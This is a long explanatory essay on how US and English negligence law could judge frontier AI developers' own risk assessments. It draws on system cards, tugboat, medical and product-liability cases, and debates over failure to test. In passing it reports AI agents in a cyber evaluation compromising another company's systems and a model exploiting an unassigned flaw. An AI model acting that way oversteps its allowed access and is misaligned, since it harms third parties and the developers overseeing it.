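# What legal standard of care should govern AI developers' own risk assessments

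## What is a developer's own risk assessment, and how does it come before a court?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's network. A risk assessment is the developer's written judgment, based on these tests, of what harm the model could cause and how likely that harm is. The developer uses it to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, or hold the model back.

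The developer does nearly all of this itself. It chooses the dangers to test for, designs many of the tests, sets the score that counts as alarming and decides whether its protections are enough. If the assessment turns out wrong, people who had no part in it may bear the loss, and a court may have to decide whether the company's work met the standard of care, the level of care the law requires of a person or firm. Nobody yet knows how US courts will apply that standard to these assessments. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models, and a November 2026 suit against five developers is still at an early stage.

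### From threat model to published report

Developers follow roughly similar steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes them in general terms in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a detailed recent example. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. This one covers the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above "High".

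A risk assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the model, by what steps and with what result. Developers usually consult specialists who know where real attackers get stuck. OpenAI considered two ways Astra's cyber abilities could cause harm: a malicious user could turn the model on well-defended systems, or the model itself could take a harmful action that nobody authorised. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems with losses in the billions of dollars. For each scenario, staff asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need.

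Developers next run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can do the dangerous thing or something close to it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three approaches. Staff can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that they already consider safe. They can test for a bottleneck, a skill whose absence keeps would-be attackers from succeeding. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack from end to end, which is more realistic but takes far more resources.

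Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. But the model might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed with the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and broke in through that. So OpenAI staff built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and there too it did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating-system kernel without advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It had a working attack against the kernel within 12 hours.

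How hard the testers try matters as much as what they test. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, better tools, more computing time, or a version of the model without its trained refusals. In its tests of browser and kernel attacks, OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents, but still describes its results as a "lower bound" because other methods could draw out more. The Forum adds that users keep finding new techniques after a release, so an ability that was out of reach at launch may become accessible months later.

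Whether a model crosses a developer's warning line can depend on how the developer scores the test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge behind biological threats, and OpenAI treats 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper figure, the score rose to 90%.

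The developer next compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer sets these thresholds in its safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user supplies only the goal.

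No score translates directly into those words, so someone has to decide what the evidence amounts to. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical; by 1 September it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was. The evidence was somewhat mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen attacks on hardened software succeed.

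In biology, by contrast, Astra fell short on all four of the current tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards for High were enough. OpenAI acknowledged that the line was difficult to set for three of the four tests, and it had relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Such below-threshold findings matter a good deal for liability because a developer that makes one has no reason under its own framework to add the next level of protection.

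When a model crosses a risk threshold, the company must decide which safeguards would make release acceptable. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release during this process. It had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the company offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access.

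Outsiders see only a summary of all this. OpenAI left details that could help attackers out of the Astra card, so a plaintiff who wanted the full internal report would probably have to obtain it through litigation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as an argument, with threat models, numbered claims, limitations and an overall assessment. One claim is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely". Such forecasts can change. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

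### What the victims of a wrong assessment must prove

Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to break into computer networks. It runs 100 trials, and the model fails every time. The developer judges the model below its threshold and releases it. Six months later, someone uses the model in an attack that costs $10 billion, and the victims sue.

Plaintiffs' most obvious claim is negligence, which is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and injury.

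Duty is probably the easiest element of negligence to establish. Under US law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and van der Merwe and colleagues argue that frontier developers already owe this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The victims don't need a contract with the company.

The standard of care applies to the element of breach, which means that the developer fell below that standard. In ordinary negligence the standard is reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent person would do in the same position. According to the AI policy organisation Fathom, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome further precautions would have been. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, while speeding in the dark along a winding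 residential road may well be. In the network case, then, the victims have to identify something the developer did badly or failed to do, such as running too few trials or giving the model poor tools.

The plaintiff must show that this failing caused the loss. If a careful test would also have found nothing and the company would have released the model in the same way, the claim fails because the flaws in the actual test made no difference. Courts tend not to hold a developer liable for a third party's misuse if a reasonable person could not have foreseen that kind of harm. Frontier developers will find it hard to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable when they have published warnings about such attacks, especially if their own threat models include a multibillion-dollar intrusion. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to differ on this, as they have over the liability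 of gun manufacturers for mass shootings. Proof is also a problem because the victims of a hack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model.

Finally, injury means the kind of harm that the law compensates, such as physical injury or property damage. Many US courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, which could make up a large part of the $10 billion.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court allowed a negligence claim of this general type to proceed. A mother alleged that her son's dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. The court relied on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and released it to the public anyway.

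### Bad outcomes, wrong predictions and careless ones

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case similar to the network attack. A company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and someone uses it to make a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable. But their example assumes that the company was careless, whereas the developer with the 100 trials did evaluate its model. A court cannot tell from the size of the loss whether that evaluation was done well.

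The developer's prediction may have been correct even though the outcome was terrible. Perhaps its threshold concerned attacks that a model can carry out alone, and the attacker was a skilled criminal who used the model for routine programming. In that case, the model was below the threshold, as the developer had judged.

A prediction can also be wrong even though the developer made it with care. The attacker may have used a prompting technique that someone invented four months after release, which even a prudent tester could not have tried. The developer may also have been unlucky. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The probability that 100 test attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that sees no successes in its test can therefore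 count honestly and still reach a false conclusion. Whether it is also careless depends on whether a prudent developer would have seen that 100 trials are weak evidence about what an attacker can do with 500.

A carelessly made prediction is different because the fault lies in how the developer reached it. Suppose the staff tested a version of the model that refuses most hacking requests, recorded each refusal as a failed attempt, and never asked what the model could do once a user got around the refusals. That assessment was careless when they signed it, and it would have been just as careless if the model had by luck turned out to be harmless, though nobody would then have had an injury to sue over. Negligence law holds a developer liable for carelessness that causes harm, but it does not make the developer guarantee its forecasts. A rule that did would be strict liability, which applies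 however careful the defendant was.

### Four routes to a judge

An assessment can reach a court in at least four ways, and the judge would look for something different in each.

- Victims can sue for damages after harm, as in the network attack. The question is whether the developer took reasonable care, and if the case reaches trial a jury will usually answer it, perhaps years later. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, so many assessments would never receive a verdict.
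- Officials can enforce a statute. Where the law obliges a developer to assess its models, or to publish a safety framework and follow it, a breach of that obligation can bring a penalty even if nobody has suffered an injury.
- Investors, customers or a consumer-protection authority can claim that the developer's statements about safety were misleading. Here the court compares what the company told the public with what it knew. A developer whose staff had privately doubted the 100 trials could be in trouble on this ground even if the tests themselves were adequate.
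- Someone who fears a future harm can ask a court to stop the training or release of a model. Such a plaintiff has no attack to point to and no loss to measure. The judge has only predictions to go on, the developer's and those of the plaintiff's experts, and must decide how far to trust them before anyone knows which is right.

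## How does negligence law decide whether enough care was taken?

American judges often decide whether a defendant took enough care by comparing the money or effort a precaution would have required with the harm it would have prevented on average. A defendant who skipped the precaution was careless if that burden was smaller than the harm. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gave the classic statement of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a dispute over a barge full of flour.

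On 3 January 1944 the bargee, who looked after the barge *Anna C*, left her at a Manhattan pier. Twenty-one hours later, while a tug's crew was moving other barges nearby, the *Anna C* broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save her, but nobody was on board to notice the leak and call them. Her owner wanted the tug companies to pay for the sinking, and the court had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving her unattended.

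Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take those precautions if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that P was high in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly shifting barges in a hurry, and that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

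When the argument is about one precaution, P must mean the amount by which that precaution would have reduced the probability of harm. Suppose the victims of the network attack, which caused a $10 billion loss, argue that the developer should have spent another $20 million on testing before release.

- If the extra testing would have cut the probability of the attack by 0.1%, then P × L is $10 million. That is less than $20 million, so there is no breach.
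- If it would have cut the probability by 1%, then P × L is $100 million, and the developer was negligent.

The break-even point is 0.2%, or one in 500. Few people could say with confidence whether a new AI model falls above or below it.

P is especially hard to estimate for a test, because a test prevents harm only if the model is in fact dangerous, the extra testing reveals the danger, the company responds, and the response stops this attack. Suppose the chances of these are 5%, 50%, 80% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a P of 1%, and the developer should have paid for the tests. If the chance that the model is dangerous is instead 0.5%, P drops to 0.1%, and the decision to release looks prudent. The developer's main evidence for that chance is its 100 failed trials. If staff ran them on a version that refuses most hacking requests, the developer's estimate may be far too low. P would then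 be too low by the same factor, which could change the verdict.

A developer whose poor tests produced a low estimate of P can't use that estimate in the formula to justify less further testing, because the standard of care is objective. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts expect the same care from everyone in a similar position, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. The relevant P is therefore the one a prudent developer would have reached with the information it had or ought to have had. Choi adds that a reasonable developer need not use cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to establish. Getting around a model's trained refusals is an ordinary part of elicitation, so a developer that skipped it would have trouble meeting this standard, while one that missed a prompting trick from the previous week's papers probably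 would not. At least in England, courts also hold a defendant to any relevant knowledge it has beyond the ordinary, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026).

B depends on which precaution the plaintiff says the developer should have taken. More trials may cost $20 million, while not releasing the model could cost the company most of what the model is worth. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that courts would consider whether the model should have been released. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he writes, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a developer that does all the standard evaluations and safety training would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that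 the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Whether he is right depends largely on how much legal protection a company gets from doing what its competitors do.

### A whole industry can be careless

In ordinary negligence, following industry custom gives a defendant some protection but not immunity. Judge Learned Hand addressed this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. At about midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey.

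The weather bureau had broadcast a warning that evening of winds "becoming fresh to strong". One of the two masters testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a similar warning. Neither tug had a working radio. The private sets on board were out of order, and the tugs' owner did not supervise them. A proper set was cheap and reasonably reliable. The owner's best defence was that hardly anybody supplied one. Only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest relied on their crews to provide them.

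Hand held the tugs responsible anyway. He wrote that what most people in a trade do is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He also gave a narrower reason, which could matter more for AI. There was no settled custom about radios. Because some tugs had them and some did not, the court could say that the ones with radios were right and the others too slack.

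Frontier developers may well be in the position of the tugs in The T.J. Hooper, which were faulted for lacking radios even though only one line had supplied them. OpenAI counted its model's refusals as successes in the cautious score on its biology test. Suppose four other companies counted them as failures. A plaintiff suing one of those four could cite OpenAI's method as a precaution the company should have taken, without having to show that the method was common. Because developers publish system cards, plaintiffs can find some of these differences without a court order.

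*The T.J. Hooper* remains good authority. The case-law database Go Syfert lists 381 citations of it. In one, from 2023, a federal court in Wisconsin cited it alongside an appeals ruling that even formal industry standards are "not dispositive as to negligence liability". But according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. In ordinary negligence, a voluntary standard therefore tends to help the plaintiff more than the company, since a jury can still find a company negligent even if it met the standard.

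Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States. They argue that courts judge negligence by "reasonable practice" rather than common practice, so a standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could count against a developer without new legislation.

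They are right that a plaintiff could use the framework in this way. But "legal force" seems too strong a term for something that a jury may consider and set aside. The framework is also vague about the most specific questions that a dispute over a risk assessment would raise. Choi points out that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure. A juror who wants to know whether 100 trials were enough won't find the answer there. A detailed system card from a competitor would probably be better evidence.

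Kierans and colleagues also rely on the tugboat case, in which they say going without a radio was common practice. Most of the carriers did go without one, but Hand had found no general custom to override, so his remark about lagging industries went further than the case required.

### The professions' privilege

Doctors have long been held to a more lenient standard, customary care, under which they are negligent only if they depart from what competent doctors do. Where doctors disagree, Choi notes, a doctor who follows a minority school has taken due care even if most of the profession thinks the treatment is wrong. Lawyers also set their own standard through customary practice. Peters (2024) quotes William Prosser, whose treatise shaped American tort law, on the medical profession's privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct, merely by adopting their own practices". Prosser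 added that the law usually denies this privilege emphatically to everybody else.

The English version dates from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). *Invitation to treat* (Gatehouse Chambers, 2023) summarises the test as whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. A defendant needs only some responsible colleagues who would have done the same, not a majority.

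The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a limit forty years later. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a two-year-old boy had suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. No doctor had come when called. The health authority admitted that this was a breach of duty, so the dispute was about causation. Its experts testified that a doctor who had come could properly have decided not to put a breathing tube into the boy's airway. The Lords held that a judge can find negligence despite supporting expert opinion if that opinion is not reasonable or responsible, which in practice means that it has no logical basis. They expected this to happen very rarely, and the boy's family lost.

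Even so, the *Bolitho* limit would give courts some power to find a bad capability evaluation negligent. Suppose experts from three other companies testify that their companies also record a refusal as a failed attempt. The judge can ask why. If the test is meant to show what the model can do for a determined attacker, and attackers routinely get around refusals, the experts may have no good answer.

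American courts have occasionally gone much further. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors about her contact lenses for years before one of them measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968. By then she was 32, had glaucoma, and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age has the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington still found the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving the jury to decide only the damages.

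The reasoning is close to Hand's formula. Giving a reliable $5 test for the disease to 25,000 young patients would cost $125,000, and most people would value a young woman's sight at more than that. But the court stressed that the test was simple, harmless and conclusive, and that it involved no judgment. Three of the judges agreed with the result but thought it was closer to strict liability, since the doctors had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed.

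Capability evaluations are seldom as straightforward as the eye-pressure test in *Helling*. Someone must choose the tools, the prompts and the number of attempts, and a negative result never fully proves that the model lacks the capability. Reading the transcripts to see whether the model failed or merely refused is more like the eye-pressure test, because it is inexpensive and does no harm. *Helling* could therefore count against a company that omitted this check, even if all its competitors had omitted it too.

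*Helling* remains an exception. The Washington court kept the rule in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), even after the state legislature passed a new statute on the care doctors owe. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a more moderate approach in a new restatement of medical malpractice law, which courts may choose to adopt.

Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, closely examines the new wording of the medical standard, which requires "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Custom is only evidence of that standard. In an illustration close to the facts of *Helling*, a patient who relies on a common-sense comparison of costs and benefits, without an expert, loses. The drafters also list situations in which common practice is a poor guide, such as when there is no established approach,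 when outsiders find it hard to tell what the practice is, or when practitioners themselves think it falls short. All of these could easily be true of frontier AI. Under the new wording, a plaintiff could call a developer's own evaluators and ask whether they had thought 100 trials were enough. If they hadn't, evidence that every other developer also ran 100 would not help the company much.

Nikolic's complaint is about the opposite situation, in which professionals sincerely approve of a practice despite evidence against it. The drafters made the state of medical knowledge relevant, but did not say whether it outweighs professional approval. He thinks approval should no longer protect a practice once the evidence shows that the practice exposes patients to harm a competent, informed provider would avoid. Many states have not yet adopted even the drafters' version. New York's highest court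 has called customary practice the "touchstone" in malpractice cases.

Under the restatement, a doctor may also win by showing that they followed an authoritative guideline, but departing from the guideline cannot by itself prove a breach. Ordinary negligence law treats industry standards in nearly the opposite way. So if courts treated AI developers as professionals, a published testing standard, which now mostly exposes them to liability, would start to help them defend against it.

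### Should AI developers have it too?

Choi thinks customary care is arguably a better fit for AI than reasonable care. He says reasonable care works well when people broadly agree about what is reasonable, but software engineers have failed for decades to agree on sound development practice. AI methods are changing even faster, and the companies and uses are too varied for a single standard. Customary care would give different approaches room to develop. He also considers stricter alternatives, such as the utmost care that innkeepers and common carriers owe their customers, but doubts anyone could say what an engineer would have to do differently to meet them.

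Choi does not think this lets the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to describe the industry's customs under oath, which would make more of them public. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, and he would like someone to compile a list of the worst ones, as public and private bodies have begun to do in cybersecurity.

Courts have reason to defer to developers who know something the jury doesn't. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that judges without deep technical knowledge could steer AI development in unintended ways while norms are still forming. The medical restatement reflects a similar concern that lay jurors cannot evaluate a professional's methods from scratch. This reason is weaker where a developer sets thresholds largely by internal discussion and a small survey, as OpenAI did in biology, because there is less settled knowledge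 to defer to. Jurors would also need expert witnesses under either standard. Under customary care, the witnesses would testify about what developers do, and under reasonable care, about what a prudent developer should have done.

The larger problem is that there are so few frontier developers. Medicine has many practitioners, most of whom gain little if the profession's standard slips. In frontier AI, a handful of companies would set the standard, and they are also the likely defendants. Choi notes that the field is small and its techniques fairly uniform, though he takes this as a reason to hope for consensus. The protection for minority schools would also be very generous, because if there are five developers, any two that share a practice make up 40% of the field.

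Competition makes this worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect one company's irresponsible practices to have a "contagion effect", weakening the others' incentives to be careful. Suppose the extra $20 million of testing would cut the probability of the $10 billion attack by 1%, but no developer does it. They would all be exposed to liability under a reasonable care standard, but not under a customary care standard. Under customary care, the first company to start testing would also gain no legal advantage over its competitors, because one company's practice is not a custom. By contrast, under Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, as soon as one company ran the tests, the others would have to explain why they hadn't.

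Choi's exception for obviously unacceptable practices would probably cover the developer that scored refusals as failures. It would not cover an industry-wide practice of running too few trials, which seems the more likely problem.

### A forecast of violence

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) is closer than the cases about eye tests and radios to the problem of predicting what strangers will do with a new technology. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a university hospital in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her in October, and her parents sued.

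The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies told the court that therapists cannot reliably forecast violence. The societies said that therapists predict violence too often and are wrong more often than right, so it would be unfair to make liability depend on such forecasts.

The court held that therapists had a duty even though their forecasts were unreliable. They had to use only the skill, knowledge and care that members of their profession ordinarily have, and they were free to use their own judgment within the range where competent therapists differ. Showing afterwards that a therapist had judged wrongly would not prove negligence. The court thought some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because the burden of a warning is small compared with the loss of a life.

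The profession's standard applied only to the prediction that a patient was dangerous. Once a therapist had reached that conclusion, or should have, the court measured the response by ordinary reasonable care. It considered how to balance the patient's interests against the potential victim's a question of social policy, not professional expertise. The same division would work naturally for an AI developer, and would give Choi about half of what he wants. The evaluators' finding that a model was below a capability threshold would be judged against what competent evaluators do, while a jury would judge the decision to release the model, and with what safeguards, by ordinary reasonable care.

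It would not answer the objection that Justice Stanley Mosk raised in *Tarasoff*. He agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the violence and then failed to warn. He would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict it. "The question is, what standards?" he wrote. If psychiatrists' predictions are inherently unreliable, there is no ordinary professional skill to compare them with, and the majority was leading the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". The case did not test the majority's rule on missed predictions, since nobody claimed that the therapists had failed to predict the violence.

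California later moved partway towards Mosk's position. According to the notes to the state's jury instruction *CACI No. 503A*, the legislature enacted section 43.92 of the Civil Code to limit therapists' liability under *Tarasoff*. Under that section, as FindLaw publishes it, a therapist is not liable for failing to predict a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An equivalent rule for AI would make developers liable only for dangers they had clear warning of, and a company that ran few tests would be less likely to get such warnings.

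## Must a developer look for dangers, and does the law punish those who do?

American manufacturers have a duty to look for dangers in their products. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), in which a federal appeals court applied Texas law to the makers of asbestos insulation. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field. The companies had to keep up with the science and test their own products as thoroughly as the danger warranted. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who worked with it.

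This is far stricter than California's current rule for therapists. A frontier developer held to *Borel* would have to test more thoroughly as the dangers in its own threat models grew more serious. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but ordinary negligence law leads to much the same result, because it also holds a developer responsible for dangers it should have known about.

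### A missing test is not enough

Many courts nevertheless refuse to let a plaintiff sue over a missing test alone. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), the Supreme Court of South Carolina agreed with Ford that there is no separate claim for failure to test. The plaintiff had not shown that a seatbelt sleeve was defective and unreasonably dangerous, and if it wasn't, the lack of a test could not have caused the injury. A federal court in Minnesota had explained the reasoning in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device. A manufacturer tests to find dangers, and when it finds one it should change the product or warn people. If the product and its warnings are adequate without the test, skipping it causes no harm.

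Bexis, a blogger at *Drug and Device Law* who calls the claim "misbegotten", has collected more than fifty such decisions. The list omits courts that went the other way, so it can't show how divided the courts are. Some of the listed courts also let juries hear evidence of poor testing. In a breast implant case, *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), the highest court in Massachusetts treated inadequate testing as relevant evidence that a design or warning was defective.

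The victims of the network attack could therefore tell the jury that 100 trials were too few, but only as evidence that the release itself was careless. They would still have to prove causation, and two decisions on Bexis's list suggest that this could be hard. In *Lindquist v. Ayerst Laboratories* (1980), the Kansas Supreme Court expected the plaintiff to prove that more tests of an anaesthetic would have produced more conclusive results. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), a California appeals court refused to presume that studies the maker of a contraceptive pill had never run would have shown that the pill caused the harm.

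### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

A company can gain by not running a test if the plaintiff then has to prove what the test would have found. Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who develop cancer decades after an exposure need research showing that the chemical can cause it. They can rarely afford to do that research, and public laboratories test only a few chemicals a year. The manufacturer could do it, but if it doesn't, the victims usually have no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

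She calls the other half of the problem a "penalty for knowledge". Some states protect a manufacturer whose research was state of the art when it sold the product, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a judge or jury decides that the research fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its protection and the plaintiffs can use its own results against it.

Wagner distinguishes between questions that science cannot answer and questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, so it would be unfair to blame a company for not running that study, but fair to blame it for skipping a basic laboratory screen. Courts make the plaintiff bear both kinds of uncertainty, and Wagner would make the manufacturer bear the second.

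Wagner reported that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) cites a 1998 government study of about 3,000 chemicals produced or imported in the largest volumes, which found a full set of basic data for only 7%. But liability only partly explains this shortage of research. Lin points out that thorough testing is expensive and that companies can't easily profit from the results, so many would skip it even if no court ever saw the results.

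AI developers differ from chemical companies in two ways that weaken Wagner's argument. They already run many evaluations, and some of the harms they might cause are noticed quickly. Wagner limits her claim to harms that appear long after exposure, since immediate injuries are easier to prove. A bank, for example, knows when someone has broken into its network. If the developer's logs show that the attacker used the model, and the model is still available, the bank's experts may be able to run the missing evaluation themselves. But they can't easily reconstruct what the developer would have done with the result. AI developers are therefore probably less tempted to skip testing altogether than to stop early, before their staff have tried the better tools or the version of the model without refusals.

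### Liability without proof of cause

Under Wagner's remedy, courts would presume that a product caused the plaintiff's illness if the manufacturer had not done minimal testing before selling it, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. The plaintiff would still have to show exposure and a serious harm that the product might plausibly cause. If the manufacturer had completed a comprehensive set of tests, published them and found little risk, nobody could sue it even if later research proved the product harmful. In other cases, the ordinary rules would apply.

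Margaret Berger, a leading scholar of evidence law, went further the same year and wanted to base liability on a company's failure to develop and disclose information about risk. Under her proposal, according to Pierce in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, plaintiffs would have to prove exposure, an injury of a type the substance might cause, and negligent failure to test or warn. The company could avoid liability only by showing that its substance could not have caused the injury or that something else did. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit.

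Pierce agrees that the existing rules discourage testing, but thinks courts would judge the adequacy of tests no better than they judge causation. The cheapest useful test of a chemical cost less than $10,000 at the time, while the research and testing behind a new drug cost an average of $231 million. Some courts had found even the drug regulator's test programme inadequate. He imagines a cancer patient who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both contain substances that cause cancer in animals, so both producers would have to persuade a jury that they had tested enough. He argues that a jury's mistake about testing rarely matters today, because the plaintiff still has to prove causation, but that it would decide the case if that requirement were removed.

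Capability evaluations vary just as widely. A developer can ask a model 60 questions or have experts direct it against a real browser for days. After an attack, a jury told only to decide whether testing was "adequate" could set the standard almost anywhere between the two.

Berger and Aaron Twerski later proposed a narrower claim, for drug patients who had lost the chance to make an informed choice. Patients could recover without proving that the drug hurt them if four conditions held:

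- The causal question was unresolved and likely to stay that way.
- The drug was for comfort or lifestyle rather than treatment.
- The patient would almost certainly have refused it if told of the risk.
- The company knew of the possible risk, or should have found it by reasonable testing, and did not pass it on.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons from "An American Tragedy"* (Bernstein, 2006) argues against the proposal using its main example, the morning sickness drug Bendectin. When the first plaintiff sued in 1977, fourteen studies had found no link between the drug and birth defects. The plaintiff's main evidence was 86 reports of babies with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin. But about 30 million women took it, and some ten thousand of their babies would have had such defects by chance. The manufacturer withdrew the drug anyway, and hospital admissions for severe morning sickness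 doubled in the United States and Canada.

Bernstein objects more broadly that no study can prove a complete absence of risk, so a plaintiff can always find an expert willing to say that some risk remained. Jurors would have to choose between paid experts on a question even vaguer than causation, and companies would respond by warning about everything.

This is a serious problem for capability evaluations too. But the Bendectin story is a better argument against Berger and Twerski than against Wagner. Under Wagner's rule, a manufacturer with fourteen studies would almost certainly have done the minimal testing, so the plaintiffs would still have had to prove causation. The informed-choice claim is also a poor fit for AI misuse, because a bank whose network is attacked never chose to use the model.

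### When the company has done the sums

A company that looks for dangers will sometimes find one and decide that fixing it costs too much. American carmakers did this in the 1970s, and it angered juries. In one case, a speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and six people in the Malibu suffered severe burns. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The trial judge cut that award to about $1.1 billion the next month.

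The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo by an engineer, Edward Ivey. He had valued each death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded bereaved families, and calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Moving the tank away from the bumper would have cost $8.59. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) argues that General Motors erred by valuing lives too low. It relied on court awards, which replace lost income, when a safety decision should use what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Economists then put that at about $7 million per life saved, which raises the benefit of preventing the fires from $2.20 to $77 a car. If moving the tank would have prevented the fires, as the plaintiffs said, General Motors was negligent by Judge Hand's formula, and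 its memo was evidence of a bad analysis, not a sound one that a jury misunderstood.

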